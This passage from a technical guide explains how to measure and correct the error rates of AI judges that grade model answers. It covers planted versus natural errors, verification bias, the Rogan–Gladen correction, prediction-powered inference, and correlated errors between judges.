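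The gap is larger between benchmarks. ProcessBench, an older test of error-finding, uses solutions from weaker generators, many of them to easier problems. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench and 2.5 on Hard2Verify. A good score on an easy set can therefore be a poor predictor of the score on a harder one, though the drop can't be attributed to the generators alone because the problems also changed.

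Planted errors take almost no effort to label, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. They can also control its type and severity. Ospanov and colleagues started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They picked a target grade at random, then inserted mistakes that should lower the solution to that grade under the problem's marking scheme. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting solutions.

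This control makes planted errors useful for finding which mistakes a judge misses. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to judge 95 proofs, each with one planted error. One used a holistic judge that read the whole proof and gave one verdict, and the other used separate judges to check each step against its stated justification.

| Planted error | Proofs | Accepted by holistic judge | Accepted by step-level judges |
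|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 12 | 3 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 16 (17%) | 5 (5%) |

The holistic judge accepted 38% of the proofs with a hidden premise but only 5% of those with an arithmetic error. Its overall false acceptance rate of 17% depends on the mix of errors, and the researchers chose to make a third of them hidden premises. The breakdown is more useful than the total because nobody knows whether a real generator makes these errors in the same proportions.

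Planted errors can bias the measured false acceptance rate in either direction. A clumsy edit may clash with the steps around it, making the error easier to spot than one the generator would make itself. But an error planted in a correct solution often leaves the final answer right, so a judge that relies on the answer may miss it. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors because they may not resemble the mistakes that models make naturally. It also matters who plants the errors. When Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions to the same six problems, the judges agreed with the reference grades somewhat better than on the human-made set, which suggests that the machine-made errors were easier to spot.

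Saldivar and Slivinski also tested their full system, Theoria, on natural errors. Theoria rewrites a solver model's answer as a chain of small justified steps, has judges check each step, and then either certifies the answer or declines to. The solver got 30 of 185 expert-level questions wrong. Theoria declined 22 of those questions and certified an answer to the other 8, or 27%, compared with the 5% of planted errors that its step-level judges missed. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, the system sometimes replaces the solver's answer before certifying it, and some of the 8 may be mistakes in the answer key. With only 30 wrong answers, the uncertainty is also large. Still, the planted-error result would probably have been too optimistic as a prediction of how the system handles its own solver's mistakes.

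Natural errors in published work are another source of labelled wrong answers. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the authors later corrected. Humans made these errors, and the papers may contain others that nobody has noticed. If a judge objects to a step that the authors never corrected, the objection could be a false alarm or a newly found error, so Barkallah and colleagues treat their count of false alarms as an upper limit.

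No other test set fully replaces a sample of a generator's own mistakes for estimating how often a judge will approve them. Such a sample matters even more when the judge and the generator are the same model, since a model may be especially likely to miss its own errors. Planted errors work better as a supplement, to test whether the judge catches dangerous but rare mistakes that a random sample might not contain.

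### When experts label only the approvals

Experts often check only the answers that the judge approved, since nobody plans to use the rest. The labelled set then contains none of the wrong answers that the judge rejected. This causes a distortion that statisticians call verification bias.

In the running example, experts who checked all 650 approved answers would find 80 wrong ones, so they could report that 12% of approvals were wrong. But they would not know how of many of the 350 rejected answers were wrong. The false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 19% (80 out of 430), if all 350 were wrong, to 100% (80 out of 80), if all 350 were right. The true rate is 20%, but the experts could not tell that from their labels. Calculating the rate from the labelled answers alone would be worse, because it gives 100% for any judge that has approved at least one wrong answer.

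The Google DeepMind study of Erdős problems has this limitation because Feng and colleagues did not have enough expert time to grade answers to all 700 problems. They graded only the 212 answers that the verifier passed, and found 137 of the 200 clear-cut ones flawed. From these results, the verifier's false acceptance rate could be anywhere between 22% and 100%.

Even the share of approvals that were wrong depends on what the verifier was supposed to check. Of the 63 answers that were technically correct, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Some of the published problem statements were faulty, and in many other cases the system misread a technical term because it hadn't been given the website's conventions. Only 13 answers addressed the intended problem. If the purpose was to find solutions to the problems Erdős intended, 187 of the 200 approvals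 (93.5%) were wrong.

*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tests models on proving lemmas, the smaller results that support a main theorem, from newly released mathematics papers. In the first round, in September 2025, each model also judged its own proofs. Experts reviewed 44 of the approved proofs and found 17% to 33% of them wrong, depending on the model.

Even if 17% of a judge's approvals are wrong, its false acceptance rate can be very low. GPT-5 judged its own proofs of roughly 240 lemmas and approved about 30, so about 5 of the approved proofs would be wrong. Its false acceptance rate was about 2% if the 210 or so proofs it rejected were all wrong, but much higher if most of them were right. The expert reviews are compatible with both possibilities.

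Later rounds had no expert review, although Peyronnet and colleagues expected the judges to be at least as reliable as before. Results from April 2026 give some reason to doubt this. Gemini 3.1 wrote proofs of 120 lemmas and approved 83 of the proofs itself, while GPT-5.5 approved 37. The two judges therefore disagreed on at least 46 proofs, and one of them must have been wrong each time, but the number of false acceptances among these mistakes can't be determined without reference labels.

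Labelling a random sample of the rejected answers too corrects verification bias. Suppose the experts in the running example label 70 of the 350 rejected answers and find 64 wrong. They labelled one in five, so they multiply 64 by five to estimate that 320 of the rejected answers are wrong. The false acceptance rate is then 80 / (80 + 320), or 20%. If they forgot to multiply by five, they would get 80 / (80 + 64), or 56%. In the Erdős study, grading a random 50 of the 488 answers that the verifier did not pass would have given a rough estimate of its false acceptance rate.

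### When the reference labels are wrong

A judge that accepts a right answer will seem to have made a false acceptance if the answer key is wrong. Saldivar and Slivinski faced this problem when they tested Theoria on questions from a cleaned-up part of Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark in which Yeadon and colleagues had found faulty answers. Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 questions, and 96 of them matched the key. Its precision, the share of certified answers that were correct, was 91.4% under this strict scoring. Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favourable" score, which gives credit when an answer differs from the key for a defensible reason, such as another reading of the question. Under that scoring, all 105 counted as correct.

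A panel of four AI models chose between Theoria's answer and the key's on each of the nine disputed questions. It consistently favoured Theoria's answer on two and the key's on one, and the other six remained ambiguous. The favourable score therefore counts as correct at least one answer that the panel judged wrong. The share of approvals that were wrong is 8.6% if the key is always right, 6.7% if the six ambiguous answers count as wrong, and 1% if they are left out.

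The panel voted twice, once with the sources of the answers hidden and once with them shown. On one question, three of the four models favoured Theoria's answer over the key's when the sources were hidden, but only one did when they were shown. Saldivar and Slivinski consider the overall effect of showing the sources minimal. Even so, hiding them is an easy precaution, and human experts should likewise label answers without seeing the judge's verdict.

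Rechecking only the disagreements also favours the system under test. It can turn an apparent error into a correct approval, but it can't reveal a case where Theoria and the key were both wrong. A fairer check would include a random sample of the 96 answers that matched and apply the same rules to competing methods. Two holistic judges that certified as many answers as Theoria scored slightly higher under strict scoring, at 92.4% and 93.3%, but they have no favourable scores to compare with Theoria's 100%.

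Label errors distort the measured false acceptance rate most for good judges. If the key in the running example wrongly marks 12 of the 600 right answers as wrong, the judge accepts about 11 of them, which raises its measured rate from 20% to 91 / 412, or 22%. A much better judge might accept only 8 of the 400 wrong answers, a true rate of 2%. If it also accepted 11 of the mislabelled answers, its measured rate would rise to 19 / 412, or nearly 5%, and more than half of its apparent false acceptances would be mistakes in the key.

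The opposite labelling mistake, marking a wrong answer as right, can hide false acceptances. If the experts and the judge miss the same subtle error, the judge's approval counts as correct. Pandit and colleagues let their annotators consult language models. The annotators could have adopted a model's mistakes this way, although three rounds of human review should have limited the problem.

Labels produced by a program can be wrong too. In *VerifierBench* (2026), Yin, Chen and colleagues began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks for AI agents, each with a program that checked whether an agent had succeeded. They built valid and invalid solutions to each task, ran the programs on them, and investigated every disagreement. They also altered individual checks in the programs to see whether any test case would expose the change. They excluded 45 tasks (17%) because of defects in the original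 programs. In 35 of these, all from one benchmark, the program counted skipped tests as passes.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

Most studies of proof grading find that judges are too lenient. The table gives false acceptance (FA) and false rejection (FR) rates for four of the judges that Pandit and colleagues tested. All four date from 2025 and are well behind the current best.

| Judge | FA, single steps | FR, single steps | FA, whole proofs | FR, whole proofs |
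|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 80% | 2% |

The weaker judges approved almost everything. GPT-4.1 had a lower false rejection rate than GPT-5, but only because it rarely rejected a proof. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, passed incomplete arguments, such as one that proved a general claim for only one case.

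*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency on university mathematics. Five models attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts graded the proofs, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven models also graded the proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher.

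An average score difference can hide false acceptances, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel out. The pass rates give a lower bound. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7% and failed 32.3%. If both rates cover the same proofs, then at least 22.5% of all proofs were false acceptances, even if the model passed every proof that the experts passed. Its false acceptance rate was therefore at least 22.5 / 32.3, or about 70%.

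*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. On average, the smaller models' false acceptance rates were 13.3 percentage points higher, while false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. (The paper calls false acceptances "false negatives".) On one of the three datasets, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort accepted 14%. These rates depend on a strict standard that counted a proof with six points out of seven as wrong.

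The researchers also found that judges sometimes repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it. At other times, a judge noticed that a justification was missing, supplied one itself and passed the proof. Judges like these seem to be assessing whether they could make the argument work, when they should be assessing the argument as written.

Changing the prompt could reverse the pattern. With one prompt, which called for strict step-by-step checking, false acceptance fell close to zero for most of the models, but they also rejected many correct proofs. GPT-5.2 did much worse overall with this prompt than with the others.

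In the olympiad-grading study by Ospanov and colleagues, some judges scored the same 48 solutions too high on average and one scored them too low. With the same prompt and one attempt per solution, Kimi K2.5 gave an average of 2.2 points too many out of seven, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 too many and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. All the solutions are variations on six problems, so these averages may not hold for other problems.

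Yin and colleagues found a strong tendency in the other direction, toward rejecting valid solutions. They asked agents to write programs that check solutions to a given task, such as changing a customer's booking or fixing a software bug. They then ran each program on hidden test cases, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid in total. Across 19 models, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6-astra, wrote programs that rejected 95% of invalid solutions and accepted 67% of valid ones.

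Most of the false rejections, 88% to 96% in the detailed records for nine models, came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, an agent wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid test solutions used the query, so the program rejected all nine. The agent missed the problem because its own tests also omitted the query, and it never confirmed that any complete valid solution would pass.

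Part of the difference between these results comes from what each verifier has to do. A judge that reads a proof can be persuaded by a fluent argument or fill in its gaps. An agent that writes a checking program has to anticipate every acceptable solution before seeing any of them, and each unnecessary requirement it adds will reject valid work. The type of task also mattered within VerifierBench. The programs accepted 79% of valid solutions on average when they only had to check which functions an agent had called, but 28% when they had to check the state of a system after the agent had acted.

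A judge's measured error rates also depend on how its verdicts are combined. In the table above, GPT-5 looks lenient on single steps, where it accepted 21% of wrong ones and rejected 6% of right ones. The same verdicts make it look strict on whole proofs, where it accepted 6% of wrong ones and rejected 14% of right ones. One rejected step is enough to reject a proof, so the judge has several chances to catch a flawed proof but also several chances to wrongly reject a sound one.

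Because prompts and combination rules can trade one kind of error for the other, a low false acceptance rate does not by itself show that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. A program that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. Youden's J takes both errors into account:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores 0. The judge in the running example scores 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. On whole proofs, GPT-5 scored 0.79 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.18. The programs that GPT-6-astra wrote for VerifierBench scored 0.62. These scores come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the three models.

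## Correcting a judge's score with its measured error rates

People often report the share of answers that a judge approves as if it were the share that are right. In the running example, the judge approves 65% of the answers, but only 60% are right. The 80 wrong answers it approves add eight percentage points to the score, and the 30 right answers it rejects subtract three.

Write s for the approval share and, as before, p for the base rate, a for the false acceptance rate and b for the false rejection rate. On average,

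s = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a = a + p × J,

where J is Youden's J, or 1 − a − b. A generator that never gave a right answer would still score a, which is 20% here. Each extra point of accuracy then adds only J points, so a generator that improved from 60% to 70% right would move from 65% to 72.5%.

The raw score is therefore too high for weak generators and too low for strong ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel when p = a / (a + b), which is 80% for this judge. The judge approves 27.5% of the harder batch, where 10% of the answers are right, and would approve about 91% of a batch where 95% were right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that some published improvements may come from these judging errors rather than from better models.

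### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (s − a) / J = (approval share + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1).

For the running example, the formula gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. For the harder batch, it gives (0.275 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.10. Both results are correct. The formula corrects the score of a whole batch but does not identify which approvals are wrong.

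In practice a and b are estimates from a calibration set, and their errors carry over into the result. If n answers have only the judge's verdict, and the calibration set contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / J².

Each term in the bracket is the sampling variance of one measured rate, weighted by how strongly that rate affects the result. The bracket is divided by J² because the correction divides by J. When J is 0.25, a one-point error in the approval share becomes a four-point error in the corrected accuracy, and the variance grows sixteenfold.

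Suppose experts label 200 further answers from the same generator, 120 right and 80 wrong. With the 1,000 unlabelled answers of the running example, the 95% interval for the corrected score is about 53% to 67%. Suppose a worse judge accepts 50% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of right ones. Like the first judge, it approves 65% of the answers and has a corrected score of 60%, but its J is 0.25 and its interval is 32% to 88%. Its raw score is only five points off here, so it would usually be closer to the truth than the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which found that the correction can also increase the typical error in epidemiology.

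The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of labels. The best ratio of wrong to right answers in the calibration set is

m₀ : m₁ = (1 − p)√(a(1 − a)) : p√(b(1 − b)).

For the running example, that means labelling about 110 wrong answers and 90 right ones out of 200. An equal split would be almost as good. On the harder batch, about 94% of the labels should go to wrong answers, and an equal split would increase the variance due to calibration by almost 80%. Since nobody knows a and b in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten answers of each kind, estimating the rates, and then choosing how to divide the rest. This requires a way to find right and wrong answers before paying experts to label them, for example by using an older collection that already has an answer key.

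### Prediction-powered inference

The 200 labels alone give an accuracy estimate of 60% (120 of 200 answers are right), with a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen margin in the same example is 6.9 points, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts have added no precision. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use how many of the labelled answers are right.

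The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses that information to measure the judge's average error on labelled answers from the generator under test. It then subtracts this error from the approval share on the unlabelled answers. If the judge approves 130 of 200 labelled answers and 120 are right, its average error is +5 points, so an approval share of 65% on the unlabelled answers is corrected to 60%.

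A tuned version called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

accuracy = share of labelled answers that are right + λ × (approval share on unlabelled answers − approval share on labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ shrinks as J shrinks, so a poor judge does little harm. The table gives the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two judges above with 200 labels and 1,000 unlabelled answers.

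| Method | Judge with J = 0.75 | Judge with J = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.9 | 28 |
| PPI | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 4.8 | 6.6 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that PPI has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. For right-or-wrong verdicts, they also showed that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. In their simulations, PPI had less bias and more efficient intervals than Rogan–Gladen across a wide range of settings.

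In return, PPI requires a stricter assumption. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones, because the judge's average error depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. That error is +5 points in the running example but +17.5 points on the harder batch. Reusing the first batch's labels on the harder batch would correct 27.5% to 22.5%, when the true figure is 10%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right figure here because it only needs a and b to stay the same. In principle, a developer using Rogan–Gladen could therefore measure a judge's rates once and reuse them for every new generator, while PPI needs new labels each time.

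### Sharing error rates between generators

Reusing the rates saves a lot of expert time, but it fails if the judge accepts one generator's wrong answers more often than another's. Suppose a second generator is also right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge accepts 30% of them rather than 20%. The judge now approves 69% of its answers. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 65%, so two equally good generators appear five points apart. For the worse judge, with J = 0.25, the same ten-point change in the false acceptance rate would create a false gap of 16 points.

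Switching to PPI does not avoid the problem. The difference in approval share between two generators is J times the difference in their accuracy, so any method that relies on shared rates has to divide by J. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with shared labels reduces exactly to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The judge's error rates are also likely to change as generators improve. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an extreme case in which a judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. If every generator correctly answers every question the judge does, any additional correct answer contradicts the judge and is marked wrong, so the best generator gets the lowest score.

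Fiedler simulated comparisons between two generators whose true accuracies differed by five points. J was fixed at 0.3 for one generator and increased for the other, and the bias of the shared correction grew steadily with the difference. Once the difference reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Measuring the rates separately for each generator removed much of the bias but left wide intervals. PPI++ with separate labels stayed close to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

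The methods did worse in a test on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, than in the simulations. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. Gemma led Qwen by 4.8 points on the biology questions. The table gives each method's estimate of that lead, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
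|---|---|---|
| Raw approval shares | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw comparison already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made it two or three times worse. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction used the 99% rate for Gemma too, so it attributed the missing approvals to wrong answers and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% instead of the true 77%.

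PPI++ got the sign of the lead right but made it about three times too large. J was close to zero for Gemma, so the method relied mostly on the labelled third of the questions, and an unlucky split probably explains part of the error.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology this check would have clearly revealed the problem, since J with Mistral Large as the judge was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics it would have missed the problem, because the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind Qwen, with intervals that excluded zero, when the two models were practically tied. The check also requires labelled answers from every generator, which removes much of the saving from sharing a correction.

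### When there are too few labels

A corrected rate can fall below 0% or above 100%. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used a judge to check whether titles recommended by four language models existed in a catalogue. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, the judge marked between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's titles as missing. After correction, three of the four rates were negative.

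The reported figures suggest that a single mistake by the judge caused these impossible results. This is a simpler explanation than Ravikumar's, which is that only three labelled titles came from outside the catalogue. Of the 40 labelled titles that were in the catalogue, the judge had wrongly rejected one, or 2.5%. For three of the four models, it had marked fewer than 2.5% of all titles as missing, so subtracting the expected false alarms gave a negative number. Software that replaces negative values with zero would hide the problem.

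Too few labels can also make the interval around a plausible corrected score too wide to be useful. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied whether models make more unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists when a user insists that they exist. An automatic scorer measured a rise of 11.3 points over a neutral prompt, while the reference labels, which came from another language model, gave a rise of 7.0. The scorer wrongly flagged about 4% of acceptable responses after the neutral prompt and 18% after the insistent one, so using one error rate for both prompts would have distorted the comparison. But with 48 labelled responses per prompt, each separate rate was estimated from only 20 to 28 of them. The corrected rise was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

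### Correcting many judges at once

When several judges grade several generators, their verdicts can be pooled. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from six of the generators, most of it specially for the study.

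Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false acceptance rates were above 75%. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. These models are now old, but their error rates matter for correction because they imply a J of only about 0.2. The worst single-judge estimate of a generator's accuracy was off by 17.6 points.

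A majority vote reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after Jain and colleagues repaired many of the missing and badly formatted verdicts. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto an item reduced it to 2.8. With the veto, the panel still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback, but it also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. These mistakes nearly cancelled because so little of the feedback was invalid. If a generator's feedback were 60% valid, the same error rates would overstate its accuracy by about 25 points. The researchers also needed labelled data to find that four vetoes worked best.

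Their other method fits the equation for the approval share to every pair of judge and generator at once. The 14 × 14 table of approval shares gives 196 observations for 42 unknowns (14 accuracies and two error rates for each judge). Penalties keep the solution close to the values the experts measured. With no labelled generators the largest error averaged 15.8 points, with one it matched the best veto, and with five it was 1.2 points. The 1.2 is not quite comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the worst result among six generators. Using five generators for calibration left only one for testing, and 1.2 is the average of six such tests. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every generator, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

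Another way to stabilise a correction is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) searches for the accuracy and error rates that best explain both the labelled and the unlabelled data, but only allows error rates within set limits. It computes these limits from the labelled answers, as intervals with a 75% probability of containing each rate. A related paper, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, takes the limits from prior knowledge of the judge instead.

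If the limits exclude the true rates, the estimate is biased, and more data will not remove the bias. The lower variance is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. On two datasets of toxic or unsafe text, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, equivalent to roughly 10% more labels. Setting separate limits for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The paper's theory covers only error rates fixed in advance, so the evidence for limits computed from the same labels as the estimate is experimental.

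### How many labels a judge can save

A judge's verdicts are almost free, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how far they can reduce the number of labels needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. However many verdicts are available, no unbiased method that uses a random sample of n labels from the generator under test can make them worth more than n / (1 − ρ²) labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.59, so 200 labels could be worth at most about 490.

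The limit is lower when the generator is at least as accurate as the judge. As long as the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, ρ² then cannot exceed 0.5, and the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. This is because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to count. If the judge in the running example kept its error rates but graded a generator that is right 95% of the time, its verdicts would be right 94% of the time and the limit would drop to 1.5.

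A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a judge approved a random 95% of that generator's answers, it would agree with the reference labels 90.5% of the time, and its approval rate would on average equal the generator's true accuracy. But its J would be zero, so its verdicts would save no labels. Checking that its average was right would still require estimating the accuracy from labels.

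Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real judges, all of which are now out of date. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the limit was below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below two for all six chatbots in a test with GPT-4 as the judge. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the limit was still below two when the generator was stronger than the judge.

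The theorem does not cover methods that accept bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, or that borrow labels from other generators. Larger savings are also possible when judging is much easier than answering, or when a strong judge grades a weak generator. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the generator, the general ceiling on savings rises from two to eight. The actual limit can be far lower. In the running example, the judge makes 11 mistakes for every 40 by the generator, which gives a ceiling of about seven, but the actual limit is 2.5.

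## Why judges make the same mistakes

People often respond to an unreliable judge by adding a second one, but in practice the two judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers. Two judges that each accept 20% of wrong answers would both accept only 4% of them (20% of 20%) if their errors were independent. The share is higher when their errors overlap.

### Conditional independence

Two judges are conditionally independent if, among wrong answers and separately among right ones, one judge's verdict gives no information about the other's. With false acceptance rates a₁ and a₂, this means

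P(both accept | answer is wrong) = a₁ × a₂.

Likewise, the chance that both reject a right answer is b₁ × b₂. The definition treats right and wrong answers separately because two good judges will often agree just by being correct. Two conditionally independent judges with the error rates of the running example agree on 90.5% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, or 81.5% of the whole batch, even though they share no more errors than chance predicts.

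Errors are correlated if they coincide more often than that. The usual measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. For false acceptances it is

φ = [P(both accept | wrong) − a₁a₂] / √[a₁(1 − a₁) × a₂(1 − a₂)].

Phi is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that accept exactly the same wrong answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula around to get the rate at which both judges accept a wrong answer:

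P(both accept | wrong) = a₁a₂ + φ√[a₁(1 − a₁) × a₂(1 − a₂)].

If two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and φ is 0.39, both accept the same wrong answer 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%, of the time. That is 41 of the 400 wrong answers, compared with 16 if their errors were independent. The maximum is 80, the number each judge accepts on its own.

Many studies compute φ over all of a judge's errors, pooling false acceptances with false rejections. Pooling alone creates a small correlation when wrong answers are harder to judge than correct ones, or the reverse. The two conditionally independent judges above would have a pooled φ of about 0.06.

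### Three sources of shared error

Some wrong answers are hard for every judge to detect. An earlier example split 400 wrong answers into 300 with plain errors, of which the judge accepts 10%, and 100 with subtle errors, of which it accepts 50%. Suppose two judges both have these rates and err independently within each group. They will both accept about 3 of the plain errors and 25 of the subtle ones. That is 28 in total, compared with the 16 expected if their errors were independent across all 400 answers. The resulting φ is 0.19, even though the judges have nothing in common except that both accept subtle errors more often.

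Models can also share misconceptions. Their training texts overlap, so several models may learn the same false statement, and a judge that has learned it will tend to accept an answer that relies on it. Shared misconceptions lead models to the same wrong answer, while difficulty alone might lead them to different ones. But the same wrong answer isn't always a sign of a shared misconception, because a badly worded question can also lead unrelated models to the same mistake.

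Finally, a judge may be lenient toward its own output or that of similar models. Researchers can test for this by having each judge grade wrong answers from several models.

It is often impossible to tell which source is responsible. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found correlated errors even between decision models and text-writing judges. It lists five possible causes: literal reading of the rubric, unstated grading conventions, shared training, a reluctance to award top grades, and disagreement among the human raters. It concludes that its data cannot separate them.

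Mistakes in the reference labels can look like shared errors too, since every judge that gets a mislabelled item right will seem to have made the same mistake. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at how 37 models answered the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of these, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

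### Measuring how alike two models are

Raw agreement between models is a poor measure of shared error because it rises with accuracy, even when the models' errors are unrelated. Two models with independent errors will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, and on 50% if each is right half the time.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 45% of the questions and both are wrong on 25%, including 20% where they choose the same wrong option.

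| Measure | These two models | Independent models with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 70% | 52% |
| Phi coefficient of their errors | 0.375 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 80% | 33% |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | 0.40 | 0 |

"Agreement when both are wrong" is how often two models choose the same wrong option on the questions they both miss. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

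The last row is a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call CAPA. It compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For one question, that is the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option), and the measure averages this over all questions. Expected agreement is

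q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1),

where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If only the chosen answers are available, each gets a probability of 1. In the example, observed agreement is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 and expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41, so CAPA is 0.24 / 0.59, or 0.40.

Unlike phi, CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers. If the two models had chosen the same wrong option on only 5% of the questions, phi would still be 0.375, but CAPA would fall to 0.15. CAPA loses this advantage when judges only accept or reject an answer, because two judges that are both wrong must have given the same verdict. Studies of judges therefore usually report phi.

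Both CAPA and the one-third baseline assume that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly, but real questions often have one tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates chance agreement on each question from the wrong answers of all the other models. This baseline shows whether two models are more alike than models in general. It would be the wrong baseline for estimating how often two judges will fail together, because that risk includes wrong answers that tempt every model.

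### The effective number of votes

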